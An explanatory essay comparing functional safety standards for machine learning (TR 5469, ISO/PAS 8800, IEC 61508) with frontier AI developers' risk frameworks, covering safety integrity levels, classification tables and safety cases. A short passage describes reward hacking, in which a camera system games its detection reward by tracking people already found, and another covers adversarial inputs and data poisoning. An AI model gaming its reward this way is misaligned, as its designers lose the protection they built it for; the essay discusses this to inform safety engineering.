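# What "safety" means in functional safety standards for machine learning and in frontier AI developers' frameworks

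## Two kinds of document that call an AI system safe

Two families of documents set out when an AI system counts as safe. One comes from safety engineering, which tries to keep factory machines, chemical plants and vehicles from injuring people. Some of its documents deal with machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They include ISO/IEC TR 5469 for protective functions in any industry, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, and UL 4600 for autonomous products such as driverless cars. The other family comes from the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier framework, a policy for managing severe risks from their strongest models.

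A standards engineer usually worries that an AI system will not be good enough at its task. For example, a car's camera system might fail to recognise a pedestrian, so the car does not brake. A frontier developer shares this worry, since a filter for blocking dangerous requests can miss some of them, but also worries that the AI will be good enough at a dangerous task, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. Better performance can therefore reduce some risks and increase others. The car becomes safer if its camera system goes from missing one pedestrian in 1,000 to missing one in 10,000. A language model that gets better at finding flaws in software is more useful, but it may also pose a new danger that the developer has to manage.

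### Harm, hazard, risk and tolerable risk

The engineers' vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) functional safety standard for all industries. Part 4 defines the terms, and TR 5469 repeats the definitions. The full text of TR 5469 is available in an identical national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk is the level of risk accepted in a given context, given the current state of the art. The definition of tolerable risk doesn't specify who accepts it. Because the level depends on the state of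 the art, it can also change over time, so a machine that was acceptable fifty years ago may not be acceptable today.

A metal press illustrates these terms. The press is the equipment under control, the machine whose hazards someone has to guard against. Its descending ram is a hazard because it can crush a hand, which is the harm. Many presses have a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening. When a hand breaks a beam, the curtain's controller stops the ram. Stopping the ram is a safety function because it brings the press to a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event.

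Suppose a worker's hand strays under the moving ram once a year, and the curtain fails to stop the ram on one such occasion in 1,000. The press will then crush a hand about once in 1,000 years instead of once a year. The curtain has lowered the probability of the injury but not its severity. The risk that remains is the residual risk. A workshop with one press might well find it tolerable, but a manufacturer with 10,000 such presses in use might not, because it should expect about ten crushed hands a year.

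Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective functions like this one working correctly. IEC 61508 ranks it second among three ways of reducing risk. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, for example by making the opening too narrow for a hand. Guards and protective devices come next, and information for users, such as a warning label, comes last. TR 5469 deals with AI in the second step and offers no method for the other two. The risk assessment covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the designer of the press must consider a worker who reaches around the curtain to save time.

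### From broken parts to learned behaviour

When engineers could build safety functions only in hardware, they concentrated on random hardware failures, such as the contacts of a relay in the light curtain welding together. They estimated how often such failures would happen and tried to reduce their number and consequences. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, attention shifted after programmable controllers arrived to systematic failures, which enter during design and development and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. If a programmer forgets to make the program switch the curtain back on after a power cut, every press running that program has the flaw. A spare copy of the controller has it too, so it can't protect the worker as it could if a relay had welded.

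To prevent such mistakes in ordinary software, engineers write down what the program must do, then review and test the code against that specification. Most of this depends on having a specification, which is difficult to write for machine learning.

If the factory replaces the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that has learned to recognise hands from photographs, the network may one day fail to recognise a hand in a dark glove. A reviewer might find no broken part and no faulty line of code. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a performance shortfall that can cause harm although nothing has broken. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on the drafting of TR 5469, defines a failure in the usual way, as a unit ceasing to provide its required function or operating in some way "other than as required". That definition is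 hard to apply here because nobody has written down everything that the network requires in order to tell a hand from the background, so the photographs have to serve as the specification.

If the training data leave out an important case, the model will be wrong about it. Adding more ordinary examples can make matters worse, because it steers the model towards common situations and away from rare ones, which may be where people get hurt. If a model continues to learn after its release, its behaviour also gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

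Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, went through the main demands of engineering safety and found difficulties with each:

- Reviewers cannot trace a requirement through a network with a very large number of variables.
- Formally proving that a deep network is correct is an NP-hard problem, one for which known methods become impractically slow as the size grows, so complete verification is out of reach for images and video.
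- Some errors remain even on the test data, and more appear in the open world.
- The probability that a network attaches to its own prediction is an unreliable warning that the prediction is wrong.

Mohseni and colleagues also cite a review of automotive functional safety by Salay and colleagues, which found that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine learning models. That figure describes the standards and techniques of several years ago. It implies that more than half of the methods still had some use, which helps to explain why the standards bodies chose to extend their existing documents. When TR 5469 appeared in 2024, mature functional safety standards did not address AI, except for some that prohibited it.

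### Safety cases and capability thresholds

One response to a missing specification is to ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for the camera on the press would have to explain which gloves, lighting conditions and hand positions the engineers tested, and why those tests are enough for this factory. UL 4600 is organised around such arguments. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also calls for an argument specific to each project, on the grounds that applications of AI vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low residual risk.

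Frontier developers have started to borrow the safety case, a much older practice in functional safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

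Frontier frameworks characteristically set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as misuse filters, monitoring, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. A model that crosses a threshold has not malfunctioned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, also from September 2026, concludes that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An engineer judging Astra only as a security-testing tool would consider that excellent performance.

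### How the frontier frameworks began

Anthropic published the first of these policies. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next capability level.

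This somewhat resembles tolerable risk, since both set a level and require protection until the risk falls below it, but the scale of harm is very different. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A fatal car crash is a severe harm to a standards engineer but falls far below that scale. Anthropic handles less extreme concerns elsewhere, including in its usage policy.

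OpenAI (2023) followed in December of that year with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out processes to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. GovAI reports that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislation now influences what developers publish, too. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

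### Who writes the documents, and who can change them

None of these documents is a law, and they differ a good deal in standing. TR 5469 is a technical report, which the certification company Nemko explains is guidance with no mandatory requirements. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, wrote it, and Egawa and Mariani add that the committee worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a lighter kind of document than a full International Standard, but it contains requirements for conformity. ISO's subcommittee for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles prepared the first edition, published in December 2024. Any national standards body interested in a subject has the right to join the relevant ISO committee, and the national bodies vote on what the committees produce. UL 4600 is a published standard from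 UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards organisation, and a panel of outside interests votes on its text.

Compliance with ISO documents is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it, so a carmaker can ignore ISO/PAS 8800. It can also send engineers to help draft the next edition, but it cannot change the text by itself.

This arrangement is slow. In November 2022, Egawa and Mariani expected TR 5469 to appear the following summer, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) came out in January 2024. Work on a successor that would set requirements, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, entered the committee's programme in May 2024. By April 2026, the companion volume of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, had only reached the end of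 voting on a committee draft.

The frontier frameworks are company policies, and the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic calls its own a voluntary framework and a "living document". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic briefs on its risk assessments. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

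Anthropic used this freedom in a smaller way when it extended an evaluation deadline that it had missed. In October 2024 it voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days past the three-month limit in its policy. The new version of the policy extended the limit to six months. Anthropic's explanation, that a short interval leads to rushed, lower-quality testing, is plausible.

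OpenAI and Google DeepMind also write their own frameworks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. By August 2026, the company was revising it because Astra was approaching the critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that threshold. No standards committee could have responded that quickly, and speed matters when models improve within months. A company can tighten its rules quickly, and Constantin also describes new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. But it can loosen them just as quickly when they would start to constrain a product it wants to release.

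## ISO/IEC TR 5469: safety as a protective function that works

TR 5469 covers three ways of combining AI with protective functions. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, as with the camera that watches the metal press for hands. They can let AI run a machine and guard it with a non-AI safety function. They can also use AI to help design a safety function, whether or not the finished function contains any AI. In each case, the system counts as functionally safe if the protective function works reliably enough to reduce the risk from the equipment under control to a tolerable level.

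This leaves out much of what people normally mean by safety. The IEC's basic guide to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004) compares two ways of protecting an electric motor from overheating. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power counts as functional safety because it has to respond correctly to an input. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to anything. Since TR 5469 deals only with protective devices like the sensor, a company could follow it closely and still overlook a simpler design that needs no AI.

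### How often a safety function may fail

IEC's guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the machine must cut the power and brake the blade to a stop within one second. Engineers derive this requirement from a hazard analysis. They also have to decide how dependable the function must be, which IEC 61508 calls its safety integrity. That depends on how badly the blade could hurt someone, from a bruise to an amputation, and on how often people lift the cover. IEC sets this function at safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), the second lowest of four levels.

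For functions that rarely have to act, a short formula links the level to the tolerable risk. It appears in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces an IEC explanation:

hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand

The demand rate is how often the function has to act, and the hazard rate is how often the dangerous event still happens. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor reaches a dangerous level once in ten years (0.1 per year), and a safety function then has to open a relief valve. If the tolerable rate of bursts is one in 2,000 years (0.0005 per year), the function may fail on at most 0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005 of demands, or 0.5%. It therefore has to cut the risk by a factor of at least 200.

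Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* lists the bands for all four levels:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The reactor therefore needs a SIL 2 function that fails dangerously no more than once per 200 demands. SIL 2 alone does not guarantee this, because it allows up to one dangerous failure per 100 demands, according to the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. These bands apply to functions that have to act no more than once a year. For functions that work more often or continuously, such as a pedestrian detector in a moving car, engineers instead limit dangerous failures per hour.

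A safety integrity level also includes requirements besides a probability. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, points out that reliability calculations cannot always include systematic faults, such as a programmer's mistake. The standards therefore require documented working methods, competent staff, and spare hardware where a single fault would be dangerous. These requirements become stricter as the level rises.

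If the relief function relied on a neural network, engineers could try to establish the 0.5% by testing. To be 95% confident, they would need about 600 consecutive test cases without a failure, because a network that failed 0.5% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. That is feasible, but higher safety integrity levels require many more test cases. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) takes a criterion from a specification for safety sensors and applies it to a network that estimates distances. At SIL 3, the probability of an unsafe output has to stay below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 25 in a billion. By the same arithmetic, engineers would need about 120 million test cases without a failure.

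Both figures assume that the test cases are independent and resemble the inputs the network will receive in service. The second assumption is harder to defend, and TR 5469 makes it a condition of any statistical estimate of a model's errors. It also suggests weighting rare but serious events in the data by their risk instead of their frequency. A test set for the relief function would then contain a far higher share of dangerous pressure rises than the plant's normal operation, where one occurs every ten years.

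### Where the AI sits, and what engineers can show about it

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly the AI can affect a safety function. It defines six usage levels, which the reactor can illustrate:

- **A1:** The AI is part of the safety system and can make its decisions automatically, such as when to open the relief valve.
- **A2:** The AI is part of the safety system but cannot make its decisions. It might look for signs that a pressure sensor is wearing out.
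- **B1:** Engineers use the AI only during development, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically. An AI tool might write the valve controller's code.
- **B2:** Engineers use the AI only during development, and the function cannot make decisions automatically. The tool might help to write a diagnostic program.
- **C:** The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. It might control the flow of chemicals into the reactor, and so change how often the pressure becomes dangerous.
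- **D:** The AI is outside the safety function, and enough separation keeps it from having any effect. It might predict product quality inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer.

The formula shows why Level C matters. If an AI controller drove the pressure too high once a year instead of once in ten years, the relief function would be allowed to fail on at most 0.05% of demands instead of 0.5%. The plant would then need a SIL 3 function, even though the valve itself had not changed.

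TR 5469 also puts AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers can show that it has the properties a safety function needs. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. For Class III, the existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify additional methods that would be sufficient. A single product can contain more than one class. For example, the software libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained network that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

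The usage level and the class together determine what an engineer can do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards and add requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate methods known at publication |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development. At level D, it may continue to learn in operation because what it learns should not affect the safety function.

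TR 5469 presents the table only as an example of a classification and does not list the additional requirements for Class II. Engineers have to work them out from the later chapters, which review known methods. A later passage recommends using the results of statistical evaluation to help justify Class II and Class III technology, although the table gives no adequate way to justify Class III at any level above D.

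The wording "at publication" leaves room for Class III to shrink. Lundteigen describes a similar dispute from the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace electromechanical relays. Many engineers objected that software was less transparent than wiring and too easy to change, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that there was no accepted way to develop it for safety. The industry developed one over the following decade, and IEC 61508 was first published in 1998. Machine learning may well follow the same path, though it is probably a harder case because engineers could at least write down what a controller's program was supposed to do.

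### Three systems classified

Suppose an engineer predicts the reactor's pressure with a linear model, multiplying the temperature and the inflow by fixed numbers and adding the results. The engineer chose the numbers from knowledge of the process, so a colleague can check each one. TR 5469 places such models in Class I. It doesn't discuss this reactor, but by its definitions a model that decides when to open the valve would be at level A1. Existing standards would then be enough. The same could hold for numbers an algorithm found in data, if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards.

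An annex to TR 5469 uses the example of a deep neural network that detects pedestrians in images from a car's cameras. The car has a mission layer, which plans the route and steers, and a protection layer, which can brake or bring the car to a protective stop. The annex places the network at level A1 because the network can take part in automated decisions in a safety-related system. It lists seven properties to examine, including whether engineers can specify what a pedestrian looks like, whether the network still works in unfamiliar conditions and whether tiny changes to an image alter the result. It puts the network in Class II because methods for dealing with these properties are available.

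That conclusion is fairly generous, because the annex analyses only one of the seven properties, the specification, and only for the training stage. It suggests that two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image and that a third also mark a random 10% of the data, which is sensible but modest. It gives no figure for how many pedestrians the network may miss. Class II means that there is a route towards showing that the detector is safe enough, whether or not anyone has completed it.

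TR 5469 does not classify large language models, so the classification here is an inference from its criteria. If a plant operator asked a large language model to read the sensor logs and shift notes and decide whether to open the relief valve, that use would be level A1. The model would most likely be in Class III, because engineers could not describe the full range of text it might receive or the correct response to all of it. They also have no established way to connect its billions of parameters to a safety requirement.

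Someone could reasonably argue for Class II if the task were narrow, for example if the model only sorted a fixed form into "vent" and "do not vent". The developers could then test it much like any other classifier. For a general assistant, the table leaves only level D. Even using the assistant to write the valve controller's code would count as level B1, which has no adequate methods for Class III technology. In practice, the engineers would probably review and test that code as they would a colleague's, and base their safety case on the code instead of the model.

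The classes do not measure how capable a model is. A language model could become much better at chemistry and remain in Class III. The linear model is in Class I even though it can do very little.

### From desirable properties to acceptance criteria

TR 5469 offers a "three-stage realization principle" for AI that existing standards cannot fully cover. It divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing new inputs to generate outputs. In machine learning, the second stage includes training and the third includes using the trained model. The division is meant to make engineers look at the data as well as the software.

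For each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, break each property into more specific topics, and find methods that address those topics. They then set criteria for accepting the results, possibly with numerical limits. Finally, they need to argue that these criteria are consistent with a general, technology-independent principle for accepting risk. One such principle is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Another, which railway engineers call GAMAB after its French initials, is that a new system should be at least as good overall as those already in use. The argument can take the form of an assurance case, which is much like a safety case.

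TR 5469 applies this to a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras on the platform send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Ordinary software turns the distances into a three-dimensional picture, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. Only the distance estimation uses machine learning, so engineers can validate the rest with existing standards.

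One of the properties the network needs is verifiability, which means that engineers can check whether it works. At the output stage this leads to four practical questions:

- How will they assess performance? They have to define a correct output and decide which inputs to test, then measure errors for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set.
- How do the results relate to existing standards for safety sensors? They trace each performance requirement in those standards to a requirement on the network.
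- How do they know that the checking itself is sound? They test combinations of conditions as well as one condition at a time, and ask independent reviewers to look at the results.
- When have they tested enough? They set a stopping rule in advance.

A stopping rule matters because a team under pressure could otherwise keep testing until it got a good result. But the example doesn't give numerical limits for how many pixels may be wrong, or say how much a wrong pixel matters if it is part of someone's foot. Those limits have to come from the risk assessment for the particular warehouse. A document for every industry probably has to be this flexible, but two companies could therefore follow the same steps and accept quite different robots.

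### What makes verification difficult

The biggest obstacle is still the missing specification. An annex to TR 5469 gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians on the road. This requirement is easy to write, but engineers would still have to define every way a pedestrian can appear, including in a wheelchair. If they leave wheelchairs out of the training and test data, the test results may look excellent even if the system misses people in wheelchairs. A vague specification can even undermine the idea of tolerable risk, because engineers cannot say how often a function may fail until they have defined what it should do.

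Engineers also can no longer test protections separately when they use a neural network. In ordinary software, they usually match each hazard with a protective measure and test that measure by itself. In a neural network, the measure might be training on a few thousand extra photographs of people in wheelchairs. This changes the same parameters that the network uses to recognise children and cyclists, so the network may become worse at recognising them. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers have to revalidate the whole system after any retraining.

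Conventional test coverage is also less informative for neural networks. A program often has separate branches for separate situations, so testers can check whether they have exercised each one. A neural network typically has no such branches and applies much the same arithmetic to every image, so a single photograph might run nearly all the code while leaving almost every situation on the road untested.

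A model's outputs can also seem random even though its computation is deterministic. The same image always produces the same result, but a slight change to the image may produce a very different one. The conditions of use can change after testing, too. TR 5469 describes a model that uses a distance sensor to judge how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If the factory speeds up the machine, the old distance may no longer be safe, even though the sensor and the model work as before.

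One partial answer to these problems is to start with the hazards and check whether the data include each of them in enough variety. Suppose engineers describe street scenes by ten attributes, such as weather and lighting, with five possible values each. That gives nearly 10 million combinations, too many to collect, but only 1,125 pairs of values, and one photograph can cover 45 of them. TR 5469 suggests covering pairs when the requirements are moderately strict and larger combinations when they are stricter. Covering every pair could still miss an accident that happens only when three conditions coincide, such as rain, darkness and a reflective coat.

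The other answer is to rely less on the model. TR 5469 prefers a sound architecture to improving the AI alone, and it describes three arrangements:

- A monitor watches for unfamiliar inputs or dangerous outputs and switches to a simple backup, which may just turn off the power.
- A supervisor keeps the AI's commands within safe limits.
- Several models work on the same problem and vote on the answer.

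Monitors can miss gaps in the training data, and classifiers often give a wrong answer with high confidence. If the limits are too tight, the AI behaves like the limiter and adds nothing. Voting helps only if the models fail on different cases. If two networks each miss 1% of hands and fail independently, both will miss the same hand once in 10,000 times. But if both miss hands in dark gloves, the second network is of little use. TR 5469 therefore recommends using different teams, training data and sensors. Morikawa and Matsubara regard it as an open question whether redundancy can reduce prediction errors as it reduces hardware failures.

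Morikawa and Matsubara found the monitor the most applicable in practice of the designs they compared. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, developers can treat the learned component as not safety-related and build the monitor to the full integrity level. The strictest requirements then apply to a component that developers know how to verify. A monitor works well when a simple check can recognise the danger, as with excessive pressure, but helps much less when recognising the danger is itself difficult, as with pedestrians.

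A human supervisor isn't a dependable substitute. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't understand why an automated car is going so slowly and takes over, unaware of black ice on the road.

### Reward hacking, unsafe exploration and attacks

Two short passages of TR 5469 cover problems that AI alignment researchers also study. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. In the document's example, a camera earns a reward for detecting people as it sweeps across an area. It learns to keep its score high by following people it has already found, so it may miss something critical elsewhere. TR 5469 suggests having an independent system check the claimed rewards and adapt to the ways the first system games its reward. Designers could also train the reward function beforehand on the desired outcome alone, with no direct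 connection to the camera's main task.

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without causing harm. If engineers forbid every dangerous action during training, the system gets few examples of danger to learn from, but if they allow random actions while it is connected to a dangerous process, it may cause the accident they want to prevent. The passage mentions software agents as well as robots and drones, but gives no method for choosing how much exploration to allow. Since the classification permits only offline learning from level A1 to C, a company that follows it would keep most of this experimentation away from a working plant.

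TR 5469 treats both problems as ways a function might fail to protect people. The camera is dangerous because it misses an event. The document does not discuss what else a system might do to obtain its reward.

TR 5469 also limits its coverage of deliberate attacks. It covers inputs that make a model give wrong answers, such as stickers on an object that cause a camera system to misread it, and malicious examples in the training data. It discusses several defences, including training the model on such inputs, and reports that some have failed. A note limits the document to keeping the function safe despite a security threat specific to AI, and excludes how to control the malevolent action that arises from a cybersecurity threat. According to IEC, IEC 61508 similarly does not cover the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from damaging a safety system.

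Separating security from functional safety is practical because the two can conflict. Anyone nearby should be able to press an emergency stop, but a security engineer might want it to require a password. TR 5469 also takes a narrow view of attackers. It allows developers, in some cases, to leave out protection against attacks that could hurt only the attackers. That is reasonable for a worker who fools the sensor on their own machine, but it assumes that the attacker wants to defeat the AI. The document has no category for someone who wants the AI to work properly and help them hurt other people, which is the main concern about misuse in the frontier frameworks.

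### The successor

TR 5469 contains only descriptions and advice. The first part of its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, would contain requirements. According to the British standards body BSI, gaps in existing functional safety standards make it difficult for industries to adopt AI.

The project began as a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, which would have combined requirements with guidance. Three parts replaced it, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples of application in Part 3. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the committee on AI and the IEC subcommittee for functional safety are writing the series in a joint working group. Their collaboration should help with a practical problem, which is that the tables of recommended software techniques in IEC 61508 contain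 little about machine learning. The tables' entry on using AI to correct faults, which Morikawa and Matsubara read as a recommendation against it, is already under review.

*Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards institute DIN, lists requirements on terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. They would apply to the same three uses as TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Manufacturers would use them together with the functional safety standards for their industry. If the committee keeps the present classification and makes it binding, a company would have to justify its choice of class and usage level. It could not claim conformity for a Class III model inside a safety function unless the new document also supplied adequate methods.

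Parts 2 and 3 would also cover, in general terms, how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. As in TR 5469, the concern is attacks on the protective function. Part 3 is the furthest advanced of the three, but it needs further approval after its committee-draft vote in April 2026 before it can be published, so TR 5469 remains the published guidance for now.

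## ISO/PAS 8800: safety as the absence of unreasonable risk in a vehicle

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which differs slightly from the definition in IEC 61508. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. Like the definition of tolerable risk, this one contains no number. ISO 26262 counts only injury and damage to people's health as harm, so property damage alone does not qualify.

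ISO/PAS 8800 applies the definition to AI by extending two older standards: ISO 26262, which covers risk from malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers risk from functional insufficiencies. For example, a car might brake automatically when a neural network recognises a pedestrian in its camera images. ISO 26262 covers a short circuit that blanks the camera, while ISO 21448 covers the network failing to recognise a crouching child even though the camera and software work as designed.

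ISO 21448 calls the crouching child a triggering condition. Engineers following the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known, then try to reduce the number of hazardous ones. They can change the design to handle known hazardous scenarios. For unknown ones, they have to do enough driving and simulation to argue that few remain.

Emergency braking needs ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, but some AI systems need only one of the first two. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery, and uses ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 without ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

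### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262 grades each hazardous event on three scales:

| Grade | Severity of injury | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe, but survival is likely | Less than 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
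| 4 | – | More than 10% of driving time | – |

The three grades together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the grades gives the same result. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A total below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a driverless car fails to brake for someone in its path. The injury could be fatal (severity 3), people are in the car's path for less than 1% of driving time (exposure 2), and nobody in the car can brake instead (controllability 3). The total is 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. If a driver is watching the road and 95% of drivers would brake in time, controllability falls to 2 and the total of 7 corresponds to ASIL A.

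Braking hard for no reason is also a hazard. In dense traffic, the car behind might cause severe injuries (severity 2), the situation is very common (exposure 4), and the driver behind can hardly control it (controllability 3). These grades add up to 9, or ASIL C. On these illustrative grades, false alarms need stricter treatment than missed pedestrians. Exposure measures how often the dangerous situation arises, not how often the system fails in it.

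As with the levels in IEC 61508, a higher ASIL brings stricter development methods and a tighter limit on random hardware failures. ASIL D requires less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. For software, ISO 26262 prescribes methods instead of a failure rate. A neural network can miss 1% of pedestrians without a hardware fault or coding mistake, so engineers can't judge from the ASIL alone whether 1% is acceptable.

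### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO limits the document to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series production road vehicles, except mopeds. The concern is undesired behaviour of the whole vehicle, and the AI can cause it through:

- **output insufficiencies**, as when the network misses the crouching child
- **systematic errors**, for example if a programmer's mistake shifts every detected person one metre to the left
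- **random hardware errors**, such as a memory fault that changes one of the network's weights.

ISO/PAS 8800 mainly addresses machine learning, but it doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so an AI assistant that writes the braking code is outside its scope. It doesn't cover the development of AI outside the vehicle either, such as a roadside camera that warns cars about pedestrians. The carmaker still has to consider how the camera's warnings could affect the car. The camera's developer can use the document as a reference if its own industry has no guidance.

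Hazard analysis is also out of scope. ISO leaves it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who use ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards. This makes sense because the danger of missing a pedestrian depends on the car's speed, brakes and other sensors. But it means the team developing the network starts with safety requirements that somebody else has derived.

### From a missed pedestrian to a set of photographs

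*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, gives a worked example that follows most of the steps for a network that detects stop signs. The same steps apply to a pedestrian detector, although the pedestrian figures below are invented for illustration.

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres per second. It needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop and another 7 metres if the system takes half a second to react, so the safety requirement is that it recognise a pedestrian at least 21 metres away. If the camera can first make out a person at 50 metres, the network has about two seconds, or 40 frames at 20 frames per second, to recognise them before the car is too close to stop.

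Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path once every 1,000 hours, and the vehicle-level analysis allows one missed pedestrian every 10 million hours. The car may then miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If a radar independently catches 99% of the pedestrians the camera misses, the camera may miss one in 100. Hawkins similarly starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and the number of signs a car would pass in that distance. The resulting requirement is that the network must detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

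Engineers then have to turn this into a requirement on the model that a machine learning team can build to and test. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what ISO/PAS 8800 recommends they work from, including the vehicle-level safety requirements, a definition of the inputs the system will receive, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. For pedestrians, the refined requirement might be to detect 99% of people in the car's path before the car is within 21 metres of them, and to locate them to within half a metre. It would have to hold for people who are walking, crouching or using a wheelchair, in all the weather and light conditions in which the car may drive.

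Each refined requirement has to trace back to a safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency. For example, the crouching child might lead to a requirement about people less than a metre tall. If the network meets its requirements only for some inputs, its developers have to report this to the vehicle team, which might then restrict where the car can drive.

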